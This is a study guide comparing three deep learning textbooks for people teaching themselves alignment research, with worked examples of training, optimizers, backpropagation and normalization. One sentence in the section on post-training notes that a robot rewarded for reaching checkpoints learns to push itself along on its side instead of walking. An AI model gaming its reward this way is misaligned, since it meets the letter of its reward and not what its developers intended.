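# Deep learning textbooks for people teaching themselves AI alignment research

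## The three textbooks and the background a reader needs

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits neural networks (long equations with adjustable numbers) to data. It produced current language models and the chatbots and agents that companies build on them. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of that work involves examining the insides of networks, training them or testing them, so they need to know how a network computes and how training changes it.

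People teaching themselves AI alignment research outside a degree can usually program and have met some calculus, linear algebra and probability, but they have no syllabus or supervisor. The standard textbooks for the machine learning they need are *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), *Understanding Deep Learning* by Prince (2023), and *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* by Bishop and Bishop (2023). They are called the Goodfellow, Prince and Bishop books below.

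### A network small enough to train by hand

Prince introduces neural networks with an example that has one input, one output and ten adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The input x goes to three *hidden units*. Each unit multiplies x by its own slope, adds an offset, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, an operation called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the three products and a final offset together. The ten parameters are the three slopes, the three offsets, the three output weights and the final offset.

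Suppose the parameters have values that give

- h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1), h3 = ReLU(x − 3)
- output = 1 + h1 − h2 + 2 × h3

For x = 2, the hidden units give 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 1 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. For x = 4, they give 4, 3 and 1, and the output is 4. The network's graph is a bent line with joints at x = 0, 1 and 3. Training a network this size changes its parameter values, which can only move the joints and change the slopes of the pieces.

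Hidden units that work side by side form a *layer*. This network is shallow because it has only one hidden layer. A deep network passes the results of one layer to the next as inputs, and Prince notes that this depth lets a network describe complicated functions with fewer parameters. Parameter counts still get large. Llorens and Bishop discuss language models with around a trillion parameters on the Microsoft podcast *AI Frontiers*, in an episode from around the time the Bishop book launched.

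Training needs examples of what the network should do, called *training data*. For example, an input of 2 should give 3, and an input of 4 should give 4. The network currently outputs 2 and 4, so it is wrong by one on the first example and right on the second. A *loss function* turns these errors into one number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common choice is the sum of the squared errors, which here is 1 + 0 = 1. In Prince's example of fitting a straight line to twelve points, two bad lines have losses of 7.07 and 10.28, and the best possible line has a loss of 0.20.

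The *gradient* is a list with one entry for each parameter, and the entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Take the output weight on the first hidden unit. At x = 2 that unit's result is 2, so a small increase in the weight raises the output by twice as much. The output is too low by one, so the increase makes the loss fall, at a rate of 4, and the entry is −4. Training moves every parameter a little way against its entry. With a step size of 0.01, one step looks like this:

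| Part of the network | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1: offset, slope, output weight | 0, 1, 1 | −2, −4, −4 | 0.02, 1.04, 1.04 |
| Hidden unit 2: offset, slope, output weight | −1, 1, −1 | 2, 4, −2 | −1.02, 0.96, −0.98 |
| Hidden unit 3: offset, slope, output weight | −3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| Final offset | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |

The third hidden unit does not change because it is inactive at x = 2 and there is no error to correct at x = 4.

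After the step, the outputs are about 2.32 and 4.60, and the loss has fallen to 0.82. The first prediction got better, but the second, which had been perfect, got worse because both depend on the same parameters. Later steps have to correct that error. Training repeats the step, recomputing the gradient each time, until the loss stops falling. This procedure for adjusting parameters to lower the loss is called *optimization*.

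A network can have a low loss on its training data and still do badly on other data. To check for this, researchers set aside other pairs, the *test data*, and never train on them. Suppose the test data consist of one pair, in which an input of 3 should give 3. Before the training step, the network outputs 2 for this input, a squared error of 1. Afterwards it outputs about 2.46, a squared error of 0.29, so the step also reduced the error on a pair it didn't use. A model's *generalization* is how well it does on data it was not trained on. A model can generalize badly because it is too simple to capture the real relationship (underfitting) or because it fits accidents of its training data (overfitting).

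A language model learns through the same loop. It predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the one that actually comes next.

### What alignment researchers use this for

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained network, so they need to know what layers and hidden units do. This is easy to see in the ten-parameter network, where the third unit is inactive until the input passes 3 and then makes the line steeper. Christopher Bishop tells Llorens that large networks also allow "perfect diagnostics". A researcher can read off what every unit is doing at every moment, try different inputs, and adjust an input to make a given unit respond more strongly. He compares this to experimental neurobiology with better instruments. Prince is less hopeful and thinks deep networks may be too big to understand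 by examining them. He says nobody knows whether a complex decision-making system can ever be fully transparent, even to the people who made it. The two views are compatible because reading a network's numbers is easier than explaining them, which is what interpretability researchers are trying to do.

Post-training turns a text-predicting model into an assistant or an agent. Alignment researchers work on it because it shapes much of how the finished system behaves. It relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives rewards for some of them, and learns to choose actions that bring high rewards on average. To explain why a learner has to explore as well as repeat what already works, Prince describes a humanoid robot that earns rewards for reaching checkpoints on an obstacle course. It may discover that it can lie on its side and push itself along with one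 leg. An alignment researcher will also notice that the robot was rewarded for reaching checkpoints, not for walking.

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, and it depends on generalization. An evaluator can run only a limited number of tests but wants to draw conclusions about situations those tests didn't cover. As with the single test pair above, the evaluator can rely on a good result only to the extent that the tests resemble the cases that matter later.

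### Who wrote the books, and for whom

Ian Goodfellow spent two and a half years writing the oldest of the three books with two Montreal professors, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio, the latter his former doctoral adviser. The finished text was free to read online by April 2016, according to KDnuggets' *New Deep Learning Book Finished, Finalized Online Version Available* (2016), and MIT Press published the 800-page printed version that November. On the book's website, Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as a resource to help students and practitioners enter machine learning, and deep learning in particular. They wrote it for university students, including those starting a research career, and for software engineers who know no machine learning or statistics and want to learn quickly.

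The second group may still find the book hard. Kim's (2016) review, also titled *Deep Learning*, lists the knowledge the authors assume, which includes programming, introductory calculus and some complexity theory. Kim also repeats the advice in the chapter on machine learning basics that novices may want a textbook with fuller coverage of the fundamentals. One of the two suggested is Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006).

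Simon Prince left his job as a research director at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory, in 2021 to write *Understanding Deep Learning*. The title is partly a joke, because he thinks nobody really understands deep learning. MIT Press released the book, which is about 540 pages long, on 5 December 2023. Prince intends it as the "spiritual successor" to the Goodfellow book, which he calls a fantastic resource that does not cover recent advances. He wants newcomers to understand the principles well enough to apply deep learning where there is no established method. He describes the book as neither very theoretical nor very practical, with no proofs and almost no code. The chapters on basic models and network designs should suit a second-year undergraduate in any quantitative subject, while those on generative models and reinforcement learning require more background. In an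 interview with RBC Borealis, he names economists, biologists and climate scientists among the people he hopes to reach.

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher then at Dalhousie University, wrote most of the ethics chapter that ends Prince's book, and Prince reworked it for engineers. The chapter opens with a section on value alignment.

The Bishop book is by a father and son. Christopher Bishop trained as a physicist and directs Microsoft's AI for Science group, and Hugh Bishop builds deep learning systems at Wayve, a self-driving car company in London. They began in the 2020 lockdown, meaning to update the 2006 textbook, and soon decided that deep learning needed a book of its own. After nearly two years of work, new jobs got in the way and they put the project aside. Then ChatGPT appeared, and, as Christopher Bishop tells Llorens, the worldwide attention it drew persuaded them to go back and complete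 the book. Springer published it in November 2023, at 649 pages. (The copyright line reads 2024, so some citations give that year.)

Springer says the book by Bishop and Bishop is for both newcomers and experienced readers, and mentions self-study as well as two-semester courses. It also says the book aims to concentrate on ideas "likely to endure the test of time". Christopher Bishop thinks there are about twenty such ideas, and hopes that someone who has really understood them could read pretty much any paper in the field. That would be very useful to a self-learner, but it is an author's hope for his own book and he offers no test of it.

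Recommendations for these books tend to come from a small circle. Bengio, a co-author of the Goodfellow book, praises the Bishop book on Springer's page. Prince thanks Christopher Bishop in his acknowledgments and recommends Bishop's 2006 textbook, as Goodfellow and his co-authors had done before him. These expert opinions are useful, but they come from people who learned the subject long ago. Sales figures provide a little more evidence about actual readers, though they don't show how many buyers learned from a book. According to Microsoft's profile page *Christopher Bishop*, the Bishop book was Springer Nature's best-selling title in both 2024 and 2025.

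### Why the date on the cover matters

In 2017, the year after MIT Press published the Goodfellow book, researchers mostly at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. The Bishop and Prince books came out about a year later, so their authors knew about both the transformer and ChatGPT.

Prince's earlier textbook, on computer vision, came out in June 2012, and he meant it to steer that field towards probabilistic models. Later that year came the paper on AlexNet, a deep network for recognizing images, which, as he told RBC Borealis, steered the field in a completely different direction. He left recurrent networks, an older design for handling sequences, out of the new book because he expected transformers to have largely replaced them by the time most of its readers came to it. He also hopes the book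 will serve as a record of what people understood about deep networks in 2023.

Goodfellow and colleagues make only small corrections to their textbook, so its content still dates from 2016. Eight of its twenty chapters cover research ideas that many people then expected to matter in the future. Those chapters are best read as a forecast and checked against what happened. Prince has continued to post corrected versions of his PDF, including one dated August 2024, and has said he plans a second edition.

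Some parts of a textbook date faster than others. The ten-parameter network trains exactly as it did in 2016, so a reader can safely learn about losses and gradients from any of the three books. Network designs date faster, and opinions about what the models can do probably date fastest. In his introduction, Prince writes that a text-generating model has learned statistical patterns in language and has no grasp of what its answers mean. Christopher Bishop, who had early access to GPT-4, told Llorens at about the same time that predicting the next word as well as possible forces a system to "effectively understand the meaning" of the text. The two had much the same evidence, and no derivation in either book will settle their disagreement, so such statements are best read as opinions from 2023.

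Both of the newer books are three years old, and Prince already counted more than 4,000 machine learning papers a month when his came out. A self-learner has to read papers to find out what alignment researchers have learned since then about post-training or interpretability.

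## Choosing a first book: prerequisites, order of topics, exercises and access

All three books explain networks with a hidden layer, like the ten-parameter network, but Prince's chapter on them starts on page 25, Goodfellow and colleagues' on page 163, and the Bishops' on page 171. The best first book depends largely on whether a reader needs the material before those pages.

| | Goodfellow book | Prince book | Bishop book |
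|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter on networks with hidden units begins | page 163 | page 25 | page 171 |
| Pages between the introductory chapter and that one | about 130 | 8 | 148 |
| Chapter on transformers begins | no such chapter | page 207 | page 357 |
| Exercises | none | in nearly every chapter | in every chapter but the first |
| Published solutions | none | some, online | chapters 2 to 10 |
| Code | none | Python notebooks | pseudocode only |
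| Free version | web pages | PDF | online reader |

### What fills the earlier pages

Prince uses his eight pages to fit a straight line to data. This simple case introduces the model, the loss, training and testing, and the next chapter replaces the line with a network. The mathematics is in 23 pages of appendices, and margin notes mark where to consult them. Prince told RBC Borealis that other books can take hundreds of pages to explain what a deep network is, which is a slight exaggeration for the two books compared here.

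Goodfellow and colleagues start with 22 pages on linear algebra, 26 on probability and information theory, and 18 on numerical computation, which includes rounding errors and gradient descent. These chapters review the subjects for people who have studied them before, and will be too fast for someone new to eigenvectors. The next 66 pages, on machine learning basics, are more useful to a self-learner. They explain overfitting, how to choose settings that training does not adjust, and the statistical reasoning behind common loss functions.

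The Bishops give 88 pages to probability and standard distributions, then 60 to what they call single-layer networks, which have no hidden units. The output is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, sometimes converted to a probability, so most statisticians would recognize these networks as ordinary regression and classification.

The difference in order affects how readers meet each idea, such as the squared error from the previous section. If the noise in the data follows a bell curve, the parameters that make the observed data most probable are the ones with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is a reason to square the errors rather than add up their sizes. The Bishops explain this on page 40, long before they introduce hidden units. Prince uses the squared error on page 19, says that there are theoretical reasons for it, and gives them on page 61, after introducing deep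 networks. Readers who dislike taking things on trust will probably prefer the Bishops' order, while Prince's suits those who need to see a use for a tool before it interests them.

Bishop and Bishop's book is also harder to skip around in, because each chapter builds on the ones before. Prince took care to avoid forward references too, but his book covers far less material before neural networks, so a reader who starts at the beginning reaches them within a day or two.

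### How much mathematics to know first

None of the three books teaches calculus from the beginning. Prince assumes only introductory linear algebra, calculus and probability for the chapters he aims at second-year undergraduates. He says readers should not need other material because his appendices review all the prerequisites, but the mathematics appendix is nine pages long, which is too short to teach these subjects to someone new to them.

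Readers know enough calculus for Prince's early chapters if they can follow, even slowly, the calculation behind the −4 for the first output weight in the previous section's gradient table. The loss on that example is (output − 3)². At the current output of 2, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 as the output grows, and the output grows by 2 for each unit added to the weight. The chain rule multiplies these two rates to give −4. Training a deep network consists largely of applying this rule many times.

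*Глубокое обучение* (Bishop and Bishop, 2025), the licensed Russian translation of the Bishops' book, names probability, linear algebra and multivariable calculus as the three areas of mathematics behind machine learning. It teaches the probability, summarizes useful linear algebra in an appendix, and assumes the basics of multivariable calculus. Short appendices also cover the calculus of variations and Lagrange multipliers, which many science graduates will not have studied.

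The exercises to their chapter on probability show how quickly the level rises. Exercise 2.2 involves four odd dice:

- Red has four 2s and two 6s.
- Yellow has a 3 on every face.
- Blue has four 4s and two 0s.
- Green has three 1s and three 5s.

Yellow beats red two times in three, because red usually shows a 2. Blue beats yellow two times in three. Green beats blue whenever green shows a 5, which is half the time, and also when green shows a 1 and blue shows a 0, which adds 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of two in three. Red beats green with the same probability, so the dice form a circle and none is best. Anyone who can multiply and add fractions can do this exercise.

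Ten exercises later, the reader has to find the area under exp(−x²/2σ²), the bell curve before it is scaled to have an area of one. The standard trick is to multiply two copies of the integral, one in x and one in y, which gives a volume over a plane. In polar coordinates, dx dy becomes r dr dθ, and the extra r makes the integral easy. The volume is 2πσ², so the area is its square root. A reader who enjoyed the dice exercise but gets lost here is ready for Prince but not yet for the Bishop book.

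*Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, is harder to rank as a first book. It covers linear algebra and probability at more length than the appendices of Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning*, but its explanations are more compressed, and it has no exercises for readers to check their understanding.

### Exercises, solutions and code

Self-learners have no teacher to point out mistakes, so they need problems with answers, or code that visibly fails when the idea behind it is wrong. The Goodfellow book is weakest in this respect. Its table of contents lists no exercises, and it has no examples in any of the main machine learning software packages. Goodfellow and colleagues invite readers to suggest exercises for the book's website. These gaps make the book hard to use as a main textbook, even for an undergraduate with a teacher.

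Prince notes in the margin when to attempt each problem, and advises doing them along the way because some help to explain the main text. Only the problems marked with an asterisk have answers on the website, presumably so that lecturers can set the others as homework. Prince also provides free Python notebooks, which the margin notes point to. They run in a browser through Google Colab and use PyTorch, a standard library for building networks. The first notebook covers background mathematics, and he suggests that readers who are rusty work through it before the second chapter.

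The Bishops have the most formal set of exercises, at roughly 80 pages in total. They grade each one from one star, for a few minutes' work, to three stars, for something much harder. They say in the preface that solutions to all of them are available on the book's website. The solutions printed with the Russian translation in 2025, however, are version 1.0 of the manual and cover only chapters 2 to 10. The Russian publisher planned to release the rest once it arrived from the authors. Chapters 2 to 10 run from probability to convolutional networks, a design used mainly for images. A self-learner with only this version could check exercises on probability and gradient descent, but would be alone with those on transformers and most generative models. (The manual is useful in another way, because it also corrects a misprint in one of the exercises.)

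The Bishop book has no code to run. It summarizes the main algorithms in boxes of pseudocode, which it says are not written for computational efficiency. Programmers who learn by changing a line of code and seeing what happens will miss having notebooks to work in.

### What the authors chose to leave out

Prince prefers to leave topics out. He told RBC Borealis that most of his regrets about his earlier textbook were about things he had put in, and that he could always add missing topics to a second edition. Besides recurrent networks, he left out neural differential equations (which treat a network's layers as one continuous process) and energy models (which give lower scores to more likely data). He omitted the last two because they need a lot of extra mathematics, which would have made the book harder to read. Within chapters, he keeps predecessors of current techniques out of the main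 text if they are no longer useful, and puts the history in the notes at the end.

The Bishops also chose ideas they expected to last over a survey of recent research. They give the example of language models, which were changing very quickly as they wrote, although the underlying transformer had stayed much the same for five years and many principles of machine learning had been known for decades. They therefore keep more old material than Prince does. They reworked relevant parts of Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook for the new one, but cut almost all of its long treatment of Bayesian methods. They left out ethics because they consider it too important and complex to treat properly in a technical book. Alignment learners may regret the omission, but would need other sources on ethics anyway.

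Goodfellow and colleagues give recurrent networks a 46-page chapter, the Bishops give them about two pages, and Prince doesn't cover them. The Bishops spend about five pages on neural differential equations, and the Goodfellow book spends more than 30 on Boltzmann machines, an early family of energy-based models. A reader who starts with Prince may later have to look up a missing topic in another book, but that is a much smaller problem than giving up early on a more comprehensive one.

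### Prices, free copies and new editions

The Goodfellow and Prince books can both be read for free. The Goodfellow book is free only as web pages, because the authors' contract with MIT Press forbids a PDF. This makes it awkward to search or read offline, and the authors suggest printing it from the Chrome browser. Prince's book is available as a free PDF, and its licence allows non-commercial sharing but not sharing altered versions. The hardback lists at $90 in the United States and £85 in Britain.

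The free version of the Bishop book is less well documented. Blinking Robots' *Deep Studying* (2023), a machine-garbled copy of the book's own website, lists a hardback, a paid PDF, a Kindle edition and a version free for anyone to use. The copy is a poor source, but the original website is a good one, and readers can check it quickly. The hardback costs about as much as Prince's. *Deep Learning Foundations and Concepts*, a page from the German bookseller Osiander, gave a list price of €85.59 in June 2026.

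None of the three books seems to have had a second English edition by December 2026. In June, Osiander was still selling the 2023 printing of the Bishop book, and Prince's original hardback was on sale in Britain. The Russian translation of the Bishop book has "second edition with solutions" on its title page, but that is the publisher's label for its own printing. Prince has said he needs to sell enough copies of the first edition before he can write a second.

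Corrections matter more to a self-learner than to a student, who can ask a lecturer whether an equation is wrong. Prince takes reports of errors by email and on GitHub. A research-centre catalogue gives 11 April 2026 as the date of the last change to his repository, *udlbook/udlbook* (2026). The current PDF of his book is therefore worth downloading, even for readers who own the hardback.

### What readers praise and complain about

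The warmest review of the Prince book is Justin Skycak's *The Best Neural Nets Textbook That I've Seen So Far*. Skycak, who wrote a study roadmap from high school mathematics to current AI and has no connection with Prince, says the book would have been "a game changer" for him when he was teaching himself machine learning. He praises its many pictures, quick examples in algebra and numbers, exercises, and notes on history and current work. He also cites an average Amazon rating of 4.8 stars from 112 reviews, which shows that buyers like the book but is weak evidence of how much they learned from it.

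Skycak is stricter than Prince about prerequisites. He recommends the book to people who know the basic mathematics and classical machine learning (simple regression and classification models). His roadmap places it in the third of four stages, after the learner has covered a lot of single-variable calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics, and has coded simple models and small networks. Prince thinks eight pages on a straight line are enough preparation. They are probably enough for understanding the later chapters, since he builds everything he needs from that example. Skycak's route would give a learner more practice at noticing when a model has gone wrong, but it would take much longer, and some people would never get to the networks.

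Criticism of the Bishop book is harder to trace to named reviewers. Skill Nation's *Christopher Bishop's Deep Learning Book* is an unsigned web page of readers' comments, so it is weak evidence, but several of the complaints are detailed enough to check. One is that the first part feels patched together from the 2006 textbook, with sections that have no clear purpose in the new one, such as long discussions of particular distributions and K-means clustering, a method for sorting data into groups. Another is that the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a way of "inverting" matrices that have no true inverse, appears on page 116 and never again. Readers also report misprints and loose definitions. The same page has high praise for the last chapters, on generative models.

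The book reuses older material, as its authors confirm, and much of it isn't specific to deep learning. Skill Nation lists eleven of the twenty chapters as specific to deep learning, and those fill 302 of the 608 pages before the appendices, or about half.

Some of the other half of the Bishops' book is more useful than the critics allow. The chapter that opens with K-means clustering goes on to introduce the evidence lower bound (page 485), a quantity that researchers try to raise when they train several kinds of generative model. Readers need it again on page 588 for diffusion models, which generate images, so anyone who skips the old-fashioned chapter will have to come back to it. The complaint about the opening chapters is fairer, at least for someone whose main aim is to understand language models.

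A minor complaint, relevant to readers switching between books, is that the Bishops write "error function" where Prince and most researchers write "loss function". They also use the letter E for it, which stands for energy as well.

### Which book for which reader

**A programmer with weak mathematics** should start with Prince, mainly because the notebooks let them run a formula on small numbers before they fully understand the notation. The notebook on background mathematics is a quick test of readiness. A reader who finds it too hard can turn to *Mathematics for Machine Learning* by Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, which both Prince and the Bishops recommend for background. It makes sense to learn some more probability before starting the generative models, where Prince expects more of his readers.

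**A physicist new to machine learning** already has the calculus and linear algebra but mostly lacks the statistical way of thinking, which the Bishops teach in their first 170 pages. They include a section on entropy from the point of view of physics. The published solutions cover most of this material, so a physicist can do the harder exercises in the early chapters and skim whatever is familiar. *Mathematics and Statistics of Deep Learning* (2025), a Washington State University course outline for mathematical students, also uses the Bishop book as the required text, with the Goodfellow book as a recommended reference. The case for starting with the Bishops is not overwhelming, though, and Prince is a better choice for a physicist who wants to be reading interpretability papers in a month, because he reaches transformers 150 pages sooner.

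**A machine learning student who wants a reference** should keep Prince's PDF at hand. It is free and searchable, and the notes at the end of each chapter sort the research literature by topic. Its bibliography is 51 pages long, compared with 16 in the Bishop book. The Goodfellow bibliography has 56 pages but stops in 2016. The Bishop book is better for looking up derivations in probability, and a library copy is enough for that. The free Goodfellow chapters cover recurrent networks and Boltzmann machines, which appear in older papers.

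## Studying optimization

The training step that changed the ten-parameter network in the first section used gradient descent, the simplest method for training neural networks. All three books teach it, along with its refinements stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam. These methods appear as settings in training scripts, and the settings are hard to choose without knowing what they do. Developers have changed how they train large models since the books came out, so learners need papers and model reports for current practice.

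### Gradient descent

Prince writes one step of gradient descent as

φ ← φ − α × g

Here φ is the list of all the parameters, g is the gradient of the loss at their current values, and α is the *learning rate*, a positive number that sets the step size. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces φ.

Two parameters are enough to show the main difficulty. Let the loss be ½(a² + 25b²), which is lowest when a and b are both zero, and start from a = 10, b = 1. The gradient is (a, 25b), or (10, 25) at this point. With a learning rate of 0.05, one gradient descent step gives (10 − 0.5, 1 − 1.25) = (9.5, −0.25), and the loss falls from 62.5 to 45.9. The second parameter has already overshot zero, while the first has barely moved.

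Each further step multiplies a by 1 − α and b by 1 − 25α. At a learning rate of 0.05, these factors are 0.95 and −0.25, so b is within 0.001 of zero after five steps, but a takes 90 steps to get below 0.1. A higher rate would shrink a faster, but at 0.08 b's factor is −1, so b flips between 1 and −1 forever. Above 0.08 the steps diverge, and at 0.09 b grows to more than 9 in ten steps. Even the best fixed rate, about 0.077, needs 58 steps to bring both parameters within 0.1 of zero.

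The limit of 0.08 is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, which is 25. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Goodfellow and colleagues call a loss ill-conditioned when its curvature is very unequal in different directions. The Bishops approximate the loss near its minimum with a bowl like this one, so their chapter is the best place to learn where the limit comes from.

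Newton's method, a *second-order* method, divides the gradient by the curvature. In the example the step is (10/1, 25/25) = (10, 1), which reaches the minimum exactly. For a network, the curvatures form a table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every parameter, so a million parameters need a trillion entries. Prince warns that the simplest form of Newton's method can move toward a maximum. His notes cover the method in a paragraph, while Goodfellow and colleagues devote seven pages to less demanding approximations.

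### Stochastic gradient descent and momentum

Computing the gradient on all the training data at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random *batch* of examples each time:

φ ← φ − α × (sum of gᵢ over the examples i in the batch)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i alone. In the ten-parameter network, a batch holding only the second training pair would change nothing, because the network already gets that pair right. A batch holding only the first pair would give the whole step. Single steps can therefore be misleading, but they point the right way on average. An *epoch* is one pass through all the training data.

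Prince fits a wavy curve with two parameters to 28 points to show why the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may help. The loss has several valleys, and plain gradient descent gets stuck in whichever one it starts in. SGD can jump out, because a step that goes downhill for one batch may go uphill for the whole data set. He adds in a footnote that deep networks are surprisingly easy to train in practice, so a learner shouldn't conclude that bad valleys are the usual reason a run fails.

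Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients:

m ← β × m + (1 − β) × g
φ ← φ − α × m

The average m starts at zero, and β, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how slowly older gradients fade. In the example, b's gradient keeps changing sign, so its terms partly cancel, while a's gradient keeps its sign and builds up. With β = 4/9 and α = 0.2, both parameters are within 0.1 of zero after 16 steps, although a rate of 0.2 would diverge without momentum. (Those settings are ideal for this bowl. With a real network, people usually start from a β of about 0.9 and adjust.)

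Prince's formulas differ from PyTorch in two ways that can confuse readers moving from the book to the notebook. He adds up the gradients in a batch, but PyTorch's standard loss functions average them. PyTorch's SGD also leaves out the factor 1 − β in his momentum formula, so with β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, its steps grow to ten times the size his formula gives.

### Adam

Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, as momentum does, and another of the squared gradient:

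m ← β × m + (1 − β) × g
v ← γ × v + (1 − γ) × g²
m̃ = m / (1 − βᵗ), ṽ = v / (1 − γᵗ)
φ ← φ − α × m̃ / (√ṽ + ε)

Adam does all of this separately for each parameter. Here t is the number of steps so far, including the current one, and γ does for v what β does for m. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The usual defaults are α = 0.001, β = 0.9, γ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

The first step again starts from (10, 1) with α = 0.05. For a, the gradient is 10, so m = 1 and v = 0.1. To correct for m and v starting at zero, we divide them by 1 − β = 0.1 and 1 − γ = 0.001. This gives 10 and 100, and the ratio 10/√100 is 1. For b, the gradient is 25, the corrected values are 25 and 625, and the ratio is again 1. Both parameters therefore move by 0.05, to (9.95, 0.95), because the size of each gradient cancels and only its sign affects the step. Without the correction, the first step would be about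 three times too long.

Adam's learning rate is therefore roughly the distance each parameter moves per step. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would leave Adam's steps practically the same but lower the limit on gradient descent's learning rate from 0.08 to 0.00008. At 0.05 per step, *a* needs more than 200 steps to cover its 10 units, so Adam is slower on this bowl than plain gradient descent at the same rate. Rates for different optimizers aren't comparable, so a learner who switches from SGD to Adam has to tune the rate again. Adam is more useful in deep networks, where gradient sizes can differ between layers and no single rate for gradient descent suits them all.

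### Backpropagation

All these methods need the gradient, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. Take a network with one hidden unit in each of two hidden layers, no offsets, and weights of 1, 3 and 0.5. An input of 2 gives hidden values of 2 and 6 and an output of 3. If the target is 2, the squared error is 1. The backward pass then goes as follows:

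- The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 as the output grows.
- The entry for the last weight is 2 × 6 = 12, because that weight multiplies 6.
- The rate for the second hidden value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the entry for the middle weight is 1 × 2 = 2.
- The rate for the first hidden value is 1 × 3 = 3, so the entry for the first weight is 3 × 2 = 6.

Backpropagation reuses derivatives from earlier steps to calculate later ones, so it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. It does have to keep all the hidden values in memory. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would instead take one run per parameter.

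Prince gives the best explanation of backpropagation for a first reading. He works through a chain of simple functions with eight parameters, then repeats the argument with matrices, and provides a notebook for each. His problem 6.5 asks for the derivatives of the ten-parameter network, so readers can check their answers against the gradient table in the first section and his online solution. The Bishops go further into automatic differentiation, which PyTorch uses to compute gradients so that users don't have to supply formulas for them. They also cover the Jacobian, a table of how each output changes with each input. Goodfellow and colleagues cover backpropagation in 20 pages of their chapter 6.

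### Initialization and normalization

Training starts from a set of weights, usually random, and their size matters a great deal in a deep network. Prince derives a rule for choosing that size in networks with ReLU units. If a layer has D inputs and its weights have variance s (a measure of their spread around zero), the layer multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ × D × s. The ½ comes from ReLU removing the negative values. Setting s to 2/D, which is known as He initialization, keeps the signal's variance steady.

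He tests this on a network with 50 hidden layers of 100 units, where the rule gives a variance of 0.02. A variance of 0.01 would halve the signal's variance at every layer, leaving about 10⁻¹⁵ of it after 50 layers. A variance of 0.1 would multiply it by five each time, up to about 10³⁵. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way on the backward pass, problems known as vanishing and exploding gradients. This is the clearest account of initialization in the three books. In the short training program that follows it, however, the text gives a starting learning rate of 0.01 but the code uses 0.1, at least in the August 2024 PDF.

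Normalization rescales numbers to keep them in a convenient range. The simplest kind rescales the input data. In a linear model, if one input is five times as large as another, the loss has 25 times the curvature along its weight, which is one way to get the narrow bowl above. Dividing that input by five makes the bowl round, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 then reaches the minimum in one step.

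Normalization layers also rescale values inside the network. Batch normalization takes one hidden unit's values across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalization does the same across the hidden units for a single example, so hidden values of 1 and 7 (mean 4, standard deviation 3) become −1 and 1. Both then apply a learned scale and offset. Many current language models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (here 5), giving 0.2 and 1.4.

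The Bishops explain normalization best, because they cover data, batch and layer normalization together in the chapter on gradient descent. Prince leaves batch normalization until chapter 11, where he needs it for very deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues cover batch normalization but not layer normalization, which appeared in July 2016, after they had finished writing.

### Which pages to read

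| | Goodfellow book | Prince book | Bishop book | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent to Adam | 286–291, 298–301 | 77–90 | 209–223 | Prince |
| Backpropagation | 197–216 | 96–107 | 233–250 | Prince |
| Initialization | 292–297 | 107–111 | 216–217 | Prince |
| Normalization | from 309 | 192–194 | 224–229 | Bishop |
| Loss surfaces and second-order methods | 275–285, 302–308 | 80–83, 92 | 210–212 | Goodfellow |

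Prince's chapters 6 and 7 total 41 pages, and the Bishops' chapters 7 and 8 total 44. Goodfellow and colleagues' chapter 8, *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, is 54 pages long and leaves backpropagation to an earlier chapter. It opens with the time and hardware needed to train a single network, which was already "days to months of time on hundreds of machines." Its 11 pages on the difficulties of loss surfaces are still worth reading after Prince, especially for someone whose training run has just failed. *Optimization*, a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, assigns the chapter together with sections 4.3 and 6.5, which cover gradient descent and backpropagation. The same selection is sensible for self-learners.

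### Learning-rate schedules and warmup

Prince writes on page 90 that Adam is less sensitive to the initial learning rate, so it doesn't need complex learning-rate schedules. This advice has not held up well. Loshchilov and Hutter had already found in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) that schedules can improve Adam substantially. In their image-classification tests, lowering the rate along a cosine curve clearly beat both keeping it fixed and dropping it suddenly.

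Developers of language models routinely use learning rate schedules. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the schedule for the larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The learning rate rises linearly to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for most of training, and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.00002. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) in batches of up to 94.4 million, so training took at least about 350,000 steps, and the initial rise took less than 1% of them.

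The initial rise in the learning rate is called *warmup*. It might help because Adam's first step moves every parameter by the full learning rate, even those whose gradients on that batch are mostly noise. Prince gives this explanation in two sentences on page 93, in his notes. The Bishops' section on schedules is only about a page long.

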